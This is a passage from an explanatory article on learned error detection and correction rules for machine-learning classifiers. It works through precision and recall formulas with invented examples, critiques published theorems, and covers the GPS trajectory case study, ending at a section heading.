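# Learned Rules That Flag Errors in Machine-Learning Model Outputs

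## How a rule can flag a model's likely errors

An error detection rule is a short logical statement, learned from labelled examples, that marks some outputs of a trained machine-learning model as probably wrong. Researchers have used these rules with models that classify GPS tracks, photographs and price series, models that find objects in aerial images, and language models that write equations. The method is called error detection rules (EDR), or error detecting and correcting rules (EDCR) when the rules also replace the outputs they flag.

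A classifier is a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from transport, in which models take a GPS track and return one of five ways of travelling (walk, bike, bus, drive or train). Some cities have rental scooters, South Asia has auto-rickshaws and Venice has boats, and the models will assign every trip on these to one of the five classes. All of these answers are wrong, and a good average score on test data doesn't help identify them. This is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use.

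Retraining on the new kinds of travel would help, but there is little data to retrain on in that setting. EDR leaves the trained model, called the base model, unchanged and adds rules that check its outputs.

### Counting the model's errors and the detector's

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) explains the rules with a hypothetical model that labels cars. The model can give one car several labels, chosen from "ford", "toyota", "dodge", "us" and "japan". A sensible output would be "dodge" and "us". Sometimes the model labels a car both "toyota" and "us", which suggests an error.

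A made-up example can show how much such a hint could help. Suppose a labelled test set contains 120 Toyotas. The model outputs "toyota" for 100 cars, and 80 of those are Toyotas. The precision of a class is the share of outputs of that class that are right, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Its recall is the share of the true members of the class that the model finds, here 80 out of 120, or about 0.67.

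That leaves 20 wrong "toyota" outputs to catch. Suppose 16 of the 100 cars also carry the label "us", and 12 of those 16 are not Toyotas. A detector that flags all 16 has its own precision and recall, which measure how well it finds errors and not how well the model finds Toyotas:

- Error precision is the share of flags that are real errors: 12 out of 16, or 0.75.
- Error recall is the share of errors that the detector flags: 12 out of 20, or 0.60.
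- Error F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

The two sets of scores are easy to confuse, and a high error F1 does not by itself mean the model's final answers have improved.

Rule learners also use support and confidence. A rule's support is the fraction of the model's outputs of a class on which it fires (16 out of 100, or 0.16), and its confidence is the fraction of those firings that are right (12 out of 16, or 0.75). Confidence equals error precision for a single rule on a single set of data, but learners compute confidence on their training examples, while studies report error precision on fresh test data, usually for many rules combined.

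Discarding flagged outputs can lower recall, because some of them may be correct. Four of the 16 flagged cars were Toyotas, so discarding all 16 leaves 76 correct outputs instead of 80 and lowers recall by 4/120, or about 0.03. Xi and colleagues therefore set a limit, ε, on how much class recall their learner may lose by discarding correct outputs. The "toyota" and "us" rule would be allowed at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.02.

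### The two rules

The fact that the car also carries the label "us" is a condition, which in this method means any true-or-false fact about an input, an output or its circumstances that may go with errors. An error detection rule joins a class to one or more conditions. For a class α and an input x it has the form

$$\text{error}_{\alpha}(x) \leftarrow \text{pred}_{\alpha}(x) \wedge \big(\text{cond}_1(x) \vee \text{cond}_2(x) \vee \dots \vee \text{cond}_k(x)\big)$$

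The arrow reads from right to left, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words: if the model outputs class α for this input, and at least one of the listed conditions holds, the output is an error. For the car model, with one condition, this becomes

$$\text{error}_{\text{toyota}}(x) \leftarrow \text{pred}_{\text{toyota}}(x) \wedge \text{cond}_{\text{us}}(x)$$

Each class needs its own list of conditions because the signs of a likely error depend on the class. For example, the label "us" is suspicious next to "toyota" but normal next to "ford".

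A correction rule gives an output a new class when a condition and an original class occur together. Its general form collects all the pairs of condition and original class that point to the same new class β:

$$\text{corr}_{\beta}(x) \leftarrow \big(\text{cond}_1(x) \wedge \text{pred}_{\alpha_1}(x)\big) \vee \big(\text{cond}_2(x) \wedge \text{pred}_{\alpha_2}(x)\big) \vee \dots$$

In the car example, Shakarian and colleagues imagine a rule that changes "toyota" to "dodge" whenever "us" is also present. Xi and colleagues' system runs detection before correction. A detection rule in effect changes an output's class to "unknown", and only these outputs can be given a new class. If no correction rule applies, the class stays unknown. Correction requires more information than detection, because evidence that a car is not a Toyota doesn't show whether it is a Dodge or a Ford.

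The rule's logical form is stricter than the evidence supports, because it labels every "toyota" with "us" an error even though a quarter of them are correct in the invented counts. Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024), in *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, list this all-or-nothing behaviour as one shortcoming of their own system and name a probabilistic version as future work.

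A conflict between labels also doesn't show which label is wrong. The car may be a Toyota that the model has wrongly labelled "us", in which case the rule rejects the correct label. Only counts from labelled examples can show whether "toyota" is usually the mistake. Once they have, the rule can also serve as a constraint, which states that certain labels cannot be true together, in this case "toyota" and "us". Someone who knows about cars could have written this constraint in advance, but the learner derives it from the model's mistakes, which matters more in fields where nobody has written the constraints down.

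### Where the conditions come from

People design the candidate conditions, and an algorithm selects which ones to use in the rules. For each class, the algorithm counts how often each candidate coincides with the model's errors and with its correct outputs. It uses these counts to build a list of conditions that catches many errors without flagging too many correct outputs, though the exact objective differs between studies. A useless candidate does little harm, since the algorithm can leave it out. But if no candidate captures the circumstance in which the model fails, the algorithm can't learn a rule about it, however much data it has.

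Domain knowledge is the most obvious source of conditions. Xi and colleagues use a condition that holds when the speed in a GPS track exceeds a threshold based on the highest speed in the training data. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) applies the rules to models that detect objects in aerial images. A condition there can concern the size of a detected object, such as whether the area of its box is far from the average for its class.

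A rule can also use the base model's other labels to flag a likely error, as in the car example. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that gives each picture of a military vehicle a broad label and a narrow one. If the broad label is "tank" but the narrow label is not one of the dataset's six tank types, such as the T-72, the "tank" label is suspect.

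A condition can also come from the output of an auxiliary model, which is another model, usually trained on the same data. Xi and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each way of travelling, so one condition is whether the "walk" classifier outputs yes. Lee and colleagues build all their conditions from other neural networks. One of their learned correction rules changes the answer to "spike" if the base model detects no price spike on a given day but a certain second network does. Writing that condition required no knowledge of metal prices, but it did require training the second network.

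For language models, the conditions have so far been properties of the output text. Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025), in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, check equations that a language model has written for a word problem. One of their example conditions is that the number of additions exceeds some limit. Another uses the entropy of the model's answers to the same prompt, given several times, which measures how widely the answers vary. Counting operations goes back to *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)* (2023), which reported that ChatGPT's probability of failure rose linearly with the number of additions and subtractions in a problem's solution. Yang and colleagues describe relying on a human expert as a limitation, and expect it to matter most for tasks too difficult or too loosely defined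 for anyone to list the likely error patterns.

In the newest study, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the designer doesn't have to invent conditions. Instead, a condition is computed from the detector's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents each object internally. A small additional model turns these numbers into a probability of error, and the condition holds when that probability passes a threshold. However, "the error probability is above 0.7" tells a reader much less about why an output was flagged than "the speed is above the training maximum".

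Building conditions on embeddings also gives up a convenience of the original method, because it requires access to the model's internals. Shakarian and colleagues do not assume access to the base model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They note that the base model need not be a neural network, although every model in the studies they review was one. If the conditions use only the model's outputs, someone who can reach the model only through a vendor's interface could still learn rules for it.

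The method needs labelled examples, because learning the rules requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Xi and colleagues allow any set of inputs with known answers, whether that is the training data, part of it, or something quite different. *Error Detection Rules*, the research group's web page at Syracuse University, describes the model's own training data as the usual choice. Using that data avoids extra labelling, but a model that fits it very closely makes few mistakes on it to learn from, and those few may not resemble the mistakes the model makes elsewhere. The number of examples can be small, and Yang and colleagues put their requirement at about 100.

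### From black-box predictors to "metacognition"

Attempts to predict a model's failures predate EDR. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues predicted failures in the vision system of a small drone that flew through dense forest and judged distances with a single camera. They collected 60,000 images together with depth measurements from a stereo camera, and used the measurements to score how well the vision system distinguished clear flight paths from blocked ones. A neural network learned features of the images and of the motion between them, and a linear support vector machine, a simple statistical model, converted these features into a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score passed 0.5 in flight, the drone stopped following its planned path and made short sideways or vertical movements until the view improved. With this safeguard, it averaged about 1,000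 metres without a crash.

Daftry and colleagues' predictor uses only the input, so it can flag a likely failure before the vision system has produced anything. It also predicted failure better than the vision system's own uncertainty estimate, which was hardly better than chance for the least reliable of the three depth estimators they tried. But the predictor gives a score without a reason, so to find out what it had learned, they had to look through the images it rejected and guess. They picked out overexposed frames, fast rotations and stretches of open ground.

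Xi and colleagues considered introspection for their GPS problem but objected that it predicts failure without explaining or correcting it. A rule shows which condition triggered it, and a correction rule can use that condition to correct the output. Their 2023 paper began the EDR line of work, but Gao, Singh and Mooney had already learned readable rules describing the errors of two question-answering systems in *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022). Those rules were mainly meant to show developers where the systems went wrong, but they were also used to improve both systems modestly.

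*Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) presents EDR as a form of metacognition, a term from psychology for the ways people monitor and steer their own thinking. It adds to an AI system f a function g that assesses f. In EDR, g yields the learned rules about when f fails. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), the counterpart of a condition is a "cue", such as the feeling that an answer is right before any reason for it comes to mind. Shakarian compares that feeling to a neural network trained to spot errors, since both signal that something is off without identifying what. In Syracuse University's *Trusting AI to Do the Hard Stuff* (2025), written for a general audience, Shakarian likens metacognitive AI to a person who notices a mistake and fixes it.

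The comparison with metacognition is loose. In EDR, a separate set of rules, learned from the base model's record, checks the model's outputs; the model does not examine itself. Psychologists' metacognition includes control as well as monitoring, such as deciding to spend more effort on a hard problem. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues, including Shakarian, argue in *Position* (2026) that monitoring and correcting errors is not enough to make a system metacognitive, and that it should also decide where to spend computing effort. Most EDR systems meet about half of that standard. The equation checker of Yang and colleagues comes closer, because it can reserve a more computationally demanding language model for cases where a rule fires.

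Most of the EDR studies come from one group of collaborators. Paulo Shakarian, who moved from Arizona State University to Syracuse University in 2025, is an author of every application study described here. His regular co-authors work at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Argentina and the US Military Academy at West Point, and much of the funding comes from American military and intelligence research agencies. Because this group chose most of the conditions, datasets and competing methods behind the published results, a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence than another success by the group.

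## What flagging and relabelling do to precision and recall

Discarding the outputs that a rule flags can raise or lower a class's precision, but it can never raise its recall, because it only removes outputs. Two formulas give the exact changes in precision and recall. Xi and colleagues derived them in 2023 by counting outputs, and Shakarian and colleagues derived them again in 2025 from conditional probabilities.

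### The two formulas

In an invented test set, a model that classifies GPS tracks outputs "bus" for 200 trips and is right about 160 of them. The set contains 200 bus trips in all, so precision P and recall R for "bus" are both 160/200 = 0.80. A candidate condition, "the top speed was above 90 km/h", holds for 30 of the 200 outputs, and 24 of those 30 trips were actually car or train journeys. The rule's support s is therefore 30/200 = 0.15, and its confidence c is 24/30 = 0.80. P, R and c are equal only by coincidence. Xi and colleagues also define support over the whole dataset, but the formulas require support over only the outputs of the class.

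Discarding the 30 fast trips removes 24 wrong outputs and 6 correct ones. That leaves 170 outputs, of which 154 are correct, so precision rises to 154/170, or about 0.906. The model now finds 154 of the 200 bus trips, so recall falls to 0.77.

The general case follows the same steps. If the model outputs the class N times, PN of those outputs are correct. The rule flags sN outputs, and a fraction 1 − c of these were correct. The precision of what remains is

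$$P' = \frac{PN - (1-c)sN}{N - sN} = \frac{P - (1-c)s}{1-s}$$

Subtracting the original precision gives the change:

$$P' - P = \frac{P - (1-c)s - P(1-s)}{1-s} = \frac{s\,\big(c - (1-P)\big)}{1-s}$$

For the bus trips this is 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.20)/0.85, or about 0.106.

For recall, let T be the number of true members of the class. The correct outputs number PN and also RT, so T = PN/R. The rule loses (1 − c)sN correct outputs, and the fall in recall is therefore

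$$R - R' = \frac{(1-c)sN}{T} = (1-c)\,s\,\frac{R}{P}$$

For the bus trips this is 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.80/0.80 = 0.03. The formula also implies that, with a recall budget of ε = 0.05 and 200 true bus trips, the rule for "bus" may discard at most 10 correct outputs, however many conditions it combines.

### When precision improves

The sign of the precision change depends only on c − (1 − P), where 1 − P is the model's ordinary error rate for the class. Shakarian and colleagues call this rate the residual, meaning the room left for improvement. Precision therefore rises exactly when errors are more frequent among outputs that meet the condition than among all outputs of the class. For the fast trips, these error rates are 80% and 20%, so precision rises.

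Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "error detecting" for a model and a class if the model's precision when the condition holds is no higher than its overall precision for that class. They prove that a condition is error detecting if and only if discarding the outputs it flags doesn't lower precision. Because the definition allows the two precisions to be equal, a condition unrelated to errors also qualifies. The table applies several possible conditions to the same 200 "bus" outputs. The last column gives the F1 of the class itself.

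| Outputs flagged | Of these, wrong | Support | Confidence | Precision after | Recall after | Class F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | – | – | – | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 30 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.906 | 0.770 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.835 | 0.710 | 0.768 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.735 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.782 | 0.665 | 0.719 |

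For the condition with 12 wrong outputs out of 30, the rule labels all 30 as errors and is wrong about 18 of them, yet precision still goes up. The more accurate the model, the lower the error rate a condition needs to raise precision. If the model is right 95% of the time on a class, any condition with an error rate above 5% raises precision, even if most of the outputs the rule flags are correct. "Error detecting" is therefore a weak property, and a condition that has it may still reduce recall by more than the gain in precision justifies.

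F1 is harder to improve than precision. It equals twice the number of correct outputs divided by the sum of N and T, so discarding outputs raises it only if confidence exceeds 1 − F1/2. For the bus trips, confidence must exceed 0.60 to raise F1, compared with 0.20 to raise precision.

Xi and colleagues show that if a rule doesn't lower precision, it lowers recall by at most sR, where s is the rule's support and R is the recall before flagging. With a support of 0.15 and a recall of 0.8, that limit is 0.12. The condition that flags 30 outputs, 6 of them wrong, reaches the limit. It has the same effect as discarding 15% of the outputs at random, which also removes 15% of the correct ones.

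Support multiplies both changes. With confidence fixed at 0.80, cutting the number of flagged trips from 30 to 10 shrinks the precision gain from 0.106 to 0.032 and the recall loss from 0.03 to 0.01. Even a very reliable condition therefore does little for the class as a whole if it almost never holds.

Both papers recommend looking for conditions with a large product of support and confidence, c·s. This product is the share of the class's outputs that are both flagged and wrong, here 24/200 = 0.12. Maximising it alone would be a mistake, because it reaches its maximum of 0.20 when the rule flags all 200 outputs, which leaves the model with no "bus" answers. Xi and colleagues' greedy learner avoids this by maximising the product within the recall budget.

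The 2023 paper's first theorem also wrongly gives this product, c·s, as a minimum for the precision gain whenever support is no greater than 1 − P. The fast bus trips meet that condition, since 0.15 is less than 0.20, but their gain is 0.106, which is below the product of 0.12. The proof assumes that the gain is larger than c·s and reaches a contradiction, which establishes the reverse of the stated result. The product is a maximum for the gain, and a rule reaches it only if it catches every error in the class or flags nothing. This mistake does not affect the exact formula, which Xi and colleagues derive correctly in their appendix.

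### No independence assumption, and what the formulas do assume

Shakarian and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the 2023 results relied on an unstated assumption, and they set out partly to show that the results don't require independence. Conditions can overlap heavily and be related to the errors in any way, and the formulas still hold as long as s and c are calculated for the whole rule by counting the outputs it flags.

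A second condition for "bus", "the track follows a railway line", holds for 20 outputs, 15 of them wrong. Ten outputs meet both this condition and the speed condition, and 9 of those are wrong. A rule that joins the two with "or" flags 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 outputs, of which 24 + 15 − 9 = 30 are wrong. Its support is 0.20 and its confidence 0.75, which gives a precision of 150/160, or about 0.94, and a recall of 0.75. Adding the two supports would give 0.25, which is too high because it counts the 10 shared outputs twice. The railway condition adds only 6 errors to those the speed condition catches, since the other 9 of its 15 meet both conditions.

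The formulas are identities, so they hold for any set of outputs, but the values in them may differ on other data. If a learner estimates c from 30 labelled trips and finds 0.80, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. The whole interval is well above 0.20, but a condition that held for only three trips would give almost no information. A learner that searches hundreds of candidate conditions will also find some that coincide with errors by chance. Distribution shift can change P, s and c all at once, and experiments are needed to test whether a condition then remains valid.

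Shakarian and colleagues also prove a bound on how common an error-detecting condition can be. It holds at least as often among the model's wrong outputs of a class as among all its outputs of that class:

$$\mathbf{P}(\text{condition} \mid \text{output } \alpha) \;\le\; \mathbf{P}(\text{condition} \mid \text{output } \alpha,\ \alpha \text{ is wrong})$$

The speed condition holds for 15% of all "bus" outputs and for 24 of the 40 wrong ones, or 60%. The 60% is the rule's error recall for the class, so support can never exceed error recall.

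They write that the result lets one judge the power of a condition by analysing only the data on which the model was correct, but the formula uses the outputs on which the model was wrong. The condition holds for 6 of the 160 correct "bus" outputs, or 3.75%, which is too low to be an upper bound on 15%. Even the correct bound is of modest practical use, because it can be very loose (60% against 15% here) and applies only once someone has established that the condition is error detecting.

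### Why correcting an error is harder than detecting it

A flag can be justified even when there is no better label to switch to. The same is true when older classifiers that can decline to answer reject a classification. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes Chow's rule, which rejects a classification when the most probable class has a probability below some threshold. The rejected class can still be the best guess available. The rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which they never are in practice.

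A different condition on the same 200 "bus" outputs, "the average speed was below 10 km/h", holds for 30 trips. Twelve were bus trips in heavy traffic, 9 were bike rides, 6 were car journeys and 3 were walks. Their error rate is 18/30 = 0.60, three times the 0.20 rate across all 200 outputs, so the flag is valid. Discarding the 30 outputs raises precision to 148/170, or about 0.87, and lowers recall to 0.74.

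"Bike" is the best alternative label, but it is worse than "bus". Changing all 30 outputs to "bike" makes 9 wrong answers right and 12 right answers wrong, so the model ends up with three fewer correct answers. Withholding the 30 answers avoids 18 mistakes but loses 12 correct answers, which is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. Relabelling has no such benefit, since it increases the number of mistakes from 18 to 21.

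Shakarian and colleagues formalise part of this in a theorem on the limits of reclassification. Let α be the class the model gave and β the proposed new class. The theorem concerns cases where

$$\mathbf{P}(\beta \text{ is true} \mid \text{output } \alpha,\ \text{condition}) \;\le\; \mathbf{P}(\beta \text{ is true} \mid \text{output } \beta)$$

Whenever this holds, relabelling the flagged outputs as β cannot raise the precision of β. The left side is the confidence of the correction rule, and the right side is the precision that β already has. After relabelling, the precision of β is the average of the two, weighted by the number of outputs in each group. If the model outputs "bike" for another 150 trips and is correct on 120 of them, its precision for "bike" is 0.80. The correction rule has a confidence of 9/30 = 0.30. Relabelling the 30 slow trips as "bike" gives 129 correct outputs out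 of 180, so the precision of "bike" drops to about 0.72. Its recall rises because 9 more bike rides are now labelled correctly.

The proof has a gap for models that can give one input several labels, because it adds the flagged outputs to the existing β outputs as if no output belonged to both groups. The hypothetical car model of Shakarian and colleagues can label one car both "toyota" and "dodge", so the groups may overlap. Suppose it labels 100 cars "dodge", 80 of them correctly. A rule flags 30 "toyota" outputs for relabelling, and 15 of those cars already carry "dodge", wrongly in 12 cases. If the other 15 are all Dodges, 18 of the 30 flagged cars are Dodges, so the theorem's requirement holds (0.60 against 0.80). Yet the precision of "dodge" rises to 95/115, or about 0.83. For models that give one class per input, such as the GPS classifiers, the theorem is sound. The car example just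 before the theorem is also misleading, since it compares how often the model outputs "dodge", whereas the theorem's requirement depends on how often the car is a Dodge.

Xi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that, for single-label models, relabelling raises the precision of the new class if and only if the correction rule's confidence exceeds that precision. They also stated that precision and recall both rise if and only if confidence rises, which is wrong in general. Suppose the model outputs "drive" for 150 trips, 120 of them correctly, out of 160 real car journeys. A correction rule that moves 5 trips to "drive", all correctly, has a confidence of 1.0 and raises precision from 0.800 to 0.806 and recall from 0.750 to 0.781. Adding another condition to the rule moves 25 more trips, 22 of them correctly. Confidence falls to 27/30 = 0.90, but precision rises to 0.817 and recall to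 0.919. The 2023 proof does not account for such cases because it assumes that every additional relabelled trip is correct.

### Losing precision is different from losing accuracy

The theorem concerns the precision of one class, but Shakarian and colleagues use it to support the wider claim that relabelling can't improve overall performance in such cases. That claim needs a separate argument. Relabelling improves accuracy when β is correct more often than α among the flagged outputs, regardless of β's precision on other outputs.

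Relabelling can raise overall accuracy while lowering the precision of the new label. Suppose that of the 30 trips above 90 km/h, 14 were car journeys, 10 were train journeys and 6 were bus trips. Relabelling all of them as "drive" gains 14 correct answers and loses 6, so accuracy improves. But only 14/30 of the relabelled trips, or about 0.47, are car journeys. This is below the model's precision of 0.80 for "drive", so that precision falls to 134/180, or about 0.74. Relabelling can also raise precision while lowering accuracy. If the model were poor at recognising bikes, with 25 correct outputs out of 100, relabelling the 30 slow trips as "bike" would raise that label's precision slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26, but leave three fewer correct answers overall.

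Their argument for the wider claim starts from a group of inputs that the model can't tell apart. A well-trained model gives the whole group its most probable class. That class may be right less often than usual, which makes the flag valid, but every other class is right even less often, so changing the whole group to any other single label must lower accuracy. The argument is sound as long as the model has chosen the group's most probable class. It stops applying when the condition adds information that the model lacked or failed to use, as the speed limit does for the fast trips, because the most probable class can then be different.

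The effect of relabelling also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a wrong output has only one possible replacement, so in the price-spike task of Lee and colleagues a detection rule also determines the new label. Relabelling then improves accuracy whenever the rule's confidence exceeds 0.5. With five classes, the errors can be spread over four alternatives, and only a confidence above 0.8 guarantees that one of them is correct more often than the original label. Below that level, correction depends on the errors being concentrated in one class. For k classes, the threshold is (k − 1)/k. This is consistent with the group's results. Shakarian and colleagues report that correction raised recall in the two-class metal study and was less effective when the classes were five ways of travelling.

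### When the right answer can be looked up

In some settings, detecting errors is harder than correcting them. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked language models' statements about molecular formulas, crystal structures and energies against reference databases. When a statement failed the check, their system gave the model the value from the database and had it answer again. The system caught between 19 and 94% of the errors, depending on the kind of statement, and repaired 80 to 97% of those it flagged.

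They give an exact formula for the error rate after such a process:

$$e_1 = e_0\,(1 - r_d\, r_p) + (1 - e_0)\,\varphi\,\rho$$

Here e₀ is the original error rate, r_d is the share of errors that the system flags, and r_p is the share of flagged errors that it repairs. The second term is the damage to correct answers, where φ is the share of correct answers that the system flags by mistake and ρ is the share of those that it makes wrong. For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. Without the damage term, the formula predicts an error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%.

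The same formula explains the failure with the slow bus trips. The rule flags 18 of the 40 wrong outputs, so r_d is 0.45, and "bike" is right for half of those, so r_p is 0.50. It also flags 12 of the 160 correct outputs, so φ is 0.075. A fixed relabelling turns all 12 into mistakes, so ρ is 1. The error rate for the 200 trips rises from 0.20 to 0.215. A language model that is given the right value and answers again has a much higher r_p, and it may keep an answer that the system flagged by mistake.

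Polat and colleagues also tested flags that didn't include a reference value. For formation energies, which measure a compound's stability, they added a second check that flagged an answer when the model's repeated answers disagreed. The share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 94% where the system could extract the values, but accuracy didn't improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, the check also flagged 94% of the correct answers. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model tried again, because the flag didn't include the correct value.

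## Movement-trajectory classifiers

Error detection rules were first applied to GPS tracks, and later studies build on the learning algorithms that Xi and colleagues wrote for this purpose. The work was part of HAYSTAC, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity that models normal human movement. The group had already built software that generates realistic journeys, and it now had to handle recorded tracks that weren't labelled with a mode of travel. It had no labelled tracks from the places where the government meant to use the system, so it tested the rules on a public dataset, GeoLife. According to Microsoft's *GeoLife GPS Trajectories*, 182 users recorded these tracks between April 2007 and August 2012.

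In the 2023 version of the study, Xi and colleagues cut the tracks into sequences of 40 points, each sequence with a single true label. They computed four series from the positions and times: speed, acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and the change in direction between consecutive points. A network uses these four series to classify each sequence as walk, bike, bus, drive or train.

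They tested three networks. The CNN is a convolutional network, which detects short patterns anywhere in the sequence. The LRCN, the best published model at the time, passes the output of convolutional layers to a second network that processes the sequence in order. The LRCNa, the group's own version of the LRCN, adds an attention component that can weight some parts of a sequence more than others.

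### The conditions

Most of the conditions come from five auxiliary models, each a yes-or-no classifier for one way of travelling. In the 2023 version, these classifiers use the LRCNa design and are trained on the same tracks as the base model, with the other four classes merged into one. If the base model outputs "bus" and the "train" classifier outputs yes, at least one of them is wrong.

The remaining conditions compare a track's speed with the highest speeds in the training data. On a scale that sets the fastest car track to 1, the fastest train track reaches 0.751. The 2023 version treats any track above 0.751 as certain to be a car journey. That is risky because each maximum depends on one track, and a single faulty GPS reading can produce an impossible speed. A faulty reading may explain the slightly odd fact that the fastest track in the data belongs to a car and not to a train.

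As Xi and colleagues describe them, the auxiliary conditions hold only when a classifier outputs yes, which limits how well the rules can handle unfamiliar transport. The most natural sign of a scooter trip would be that all five classifiers output no, but no condition covers that case. The speed conditions would help only if the scooter went faster than the training tracks of the class the model assigned it.

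### DetRuleLearn step by step

The detection algorithm, DetRuleLearn, builds the rule for one class at a time. It needs the model's outputs of that class, their true labels, the candidate conditions and the recall budget ε. Multiplying ε by the number of true members of the class gives the number of correct outputs that the rule may discard. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each condition, count the wrong outputs and the correct outputs that the rule would flag if it included this condition.
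2. Set aside every condition that would take the number of correct outputs over the budget.
3. From the rest, add the condition that gives the rule the most wrong outputs.
4. Count again with the enlarged rule, and stop when no remaining condition fits the budget.

The table shows a full run on an invented "bus" example with 160 correct outputs, 40 wrong ones and 200 real bus trips. With ε = 0.05, the rule may discard up to 10 correct outputs. Each cell gives the totals for the whole rule, including the new condition.

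| Condition | On its own | Added to "fast" | Added to "fast" and "railway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: top speed above 90 km/h | 24 wrong, 6 correct | already in the rule | already in the rule |
| Railway: the track follows a railway line | 15 wrong, 5 correct | 30 wrong, 10 correct | already in the rule |
| Train: the "train" classifier answers yes | 14 wrong, 4 correct | 26 wrong, 9 correct | 30 wrong, 13 correct |
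| Slow: average speed below 10 km/h | 18 wrong, 12 correct | over budget | over budget |

In the first round the slow condition drops out, because it would discard 12 correct outputs. It can't come back later, since adding conditions never makes a rule flag fewer outputs. Of the other three, the fast condition catches the most errors, so it goes into the rule. In the second round the railway condition raises the number of errors caught to 30 and the "train" classifier raises it only to 26, so the algorithm adds the railway condition. That uses up the budget exactly. The "train" classifier would now take the number of discarded correct outputs to 13, and the algorithm stops with this rule:

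$$\text{error}_{\text{bus}}(x) \leftarrow \text{pred}_{\text{bus}}(x) \wedge \big(\text{fast}(x) \vee \text{railway}(x)\big)$$

With this rule, "bus" has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.75.

A larger budget can make the rule worse. With ε = 0.07, the rule may discard 14 correct outputs, so the "train" classifier fits the budget in the third round and DetRuleLearn adds it. This condition catches no error that the other two miss, and it discards three more correctly classified bus trips. Recall falls to 0.735 and precision falls from 0.938 to 0.936. The published algorithm checks that a condition fits the budget but not that it catches new errors, so it excludes a useless condition only if the budget is too small for it. An easy fix would be to stop when no condition catches a new error.

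Xi and colleagues varied ε for the LRCN on test data that resembled the training data. Recall never fell by more than ε, although the learner enforces this limit only on the data it learns from. Larger values of ε gave higher precision and lower recall, as the formulas predict. Recall often fell by much less than ε, probably in part because each condition lowers recall by a discrete amount, so the learner can stop before reaching the limit. Correction rules also return some tracks to their true class, which offsets some of the loss. The best ε for F1 differed between classes, which suggests setting a separate value for each, but Xi and colleagues left that for later work.

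### Diminishing returns and the greedy search

DetRuleLearn is a greedy algorithm: it makes the best single addition at each step and never reconsiders. Xi and colleagues justify this with submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the number of errors that a set of conditions S catches. The function f is submodular if, for any set S contained in a larger set T and any condition x outside T,

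$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T)$$

A condition adds at least as much to a small rule as to a larger one that contains it. The "train" classifier catches 14 errors on its own, but it adds only 2 to a rule that already has the fast condition and none to the finished rule. It discards 4 correct outputs on its own and adds 3 to the number discarded by each of those two rules. Both counts are submodular because the conditions in a rule can overlap, and an output that two conditions flag counts only once.

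Finding the best set of conditions can take a very long time, since n conditions form 2ⁿ possible sets. For problems where both the gain and the cost are submodular, Xi and colleagues cite a theorem by Rishabh Iyer and Jeff Bilmes, which guarantees that a greedy search gets within some factor of the best result. The 2023 version gives that factor as 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of candidate conditions.

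This guarantee is weak. With ten candidate conditions, it ensures only a tenth of the best possible result. To see why it holds, suppose the best rule within the budget uses m conditions. Each would also fit the budget alone, and by diminishing returns, together they catch at most m times as many errors as the best of them does alone. The greedy search starts with a condition at least that good, so it catches at least 1/m of the errors that the best rule catches.

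The search can also do badly in practice, because it chooses conditions by how many errors they catch, regardless of how much of the budget they use. Suppose one condition catches 16 errors and loses 10 correct outputs, while three others each catch 12 different errors and lose 3 correct outputs. With a budget of 10, DetRuleLearn takes the first condition, which uses the whole budget. The other three would have caught 36 errors together, and an algorithm that ranked conditions by errors caught per correct output lost would have chosen them.

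A greedy search is unnecessary when there are few candidate conditions. Ten conditions form only 1,024 sets, and a computer can quickly try all of them for each class. Greedy search becomes useful with hundreds of conditions, because its running time grows at most with the square of the number of conditions and in proportion to the number of examples. For the GPS system, training the five auxiliary networks surely takes far longer than learning the rules.

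### CorrRuleLearn and the combined system

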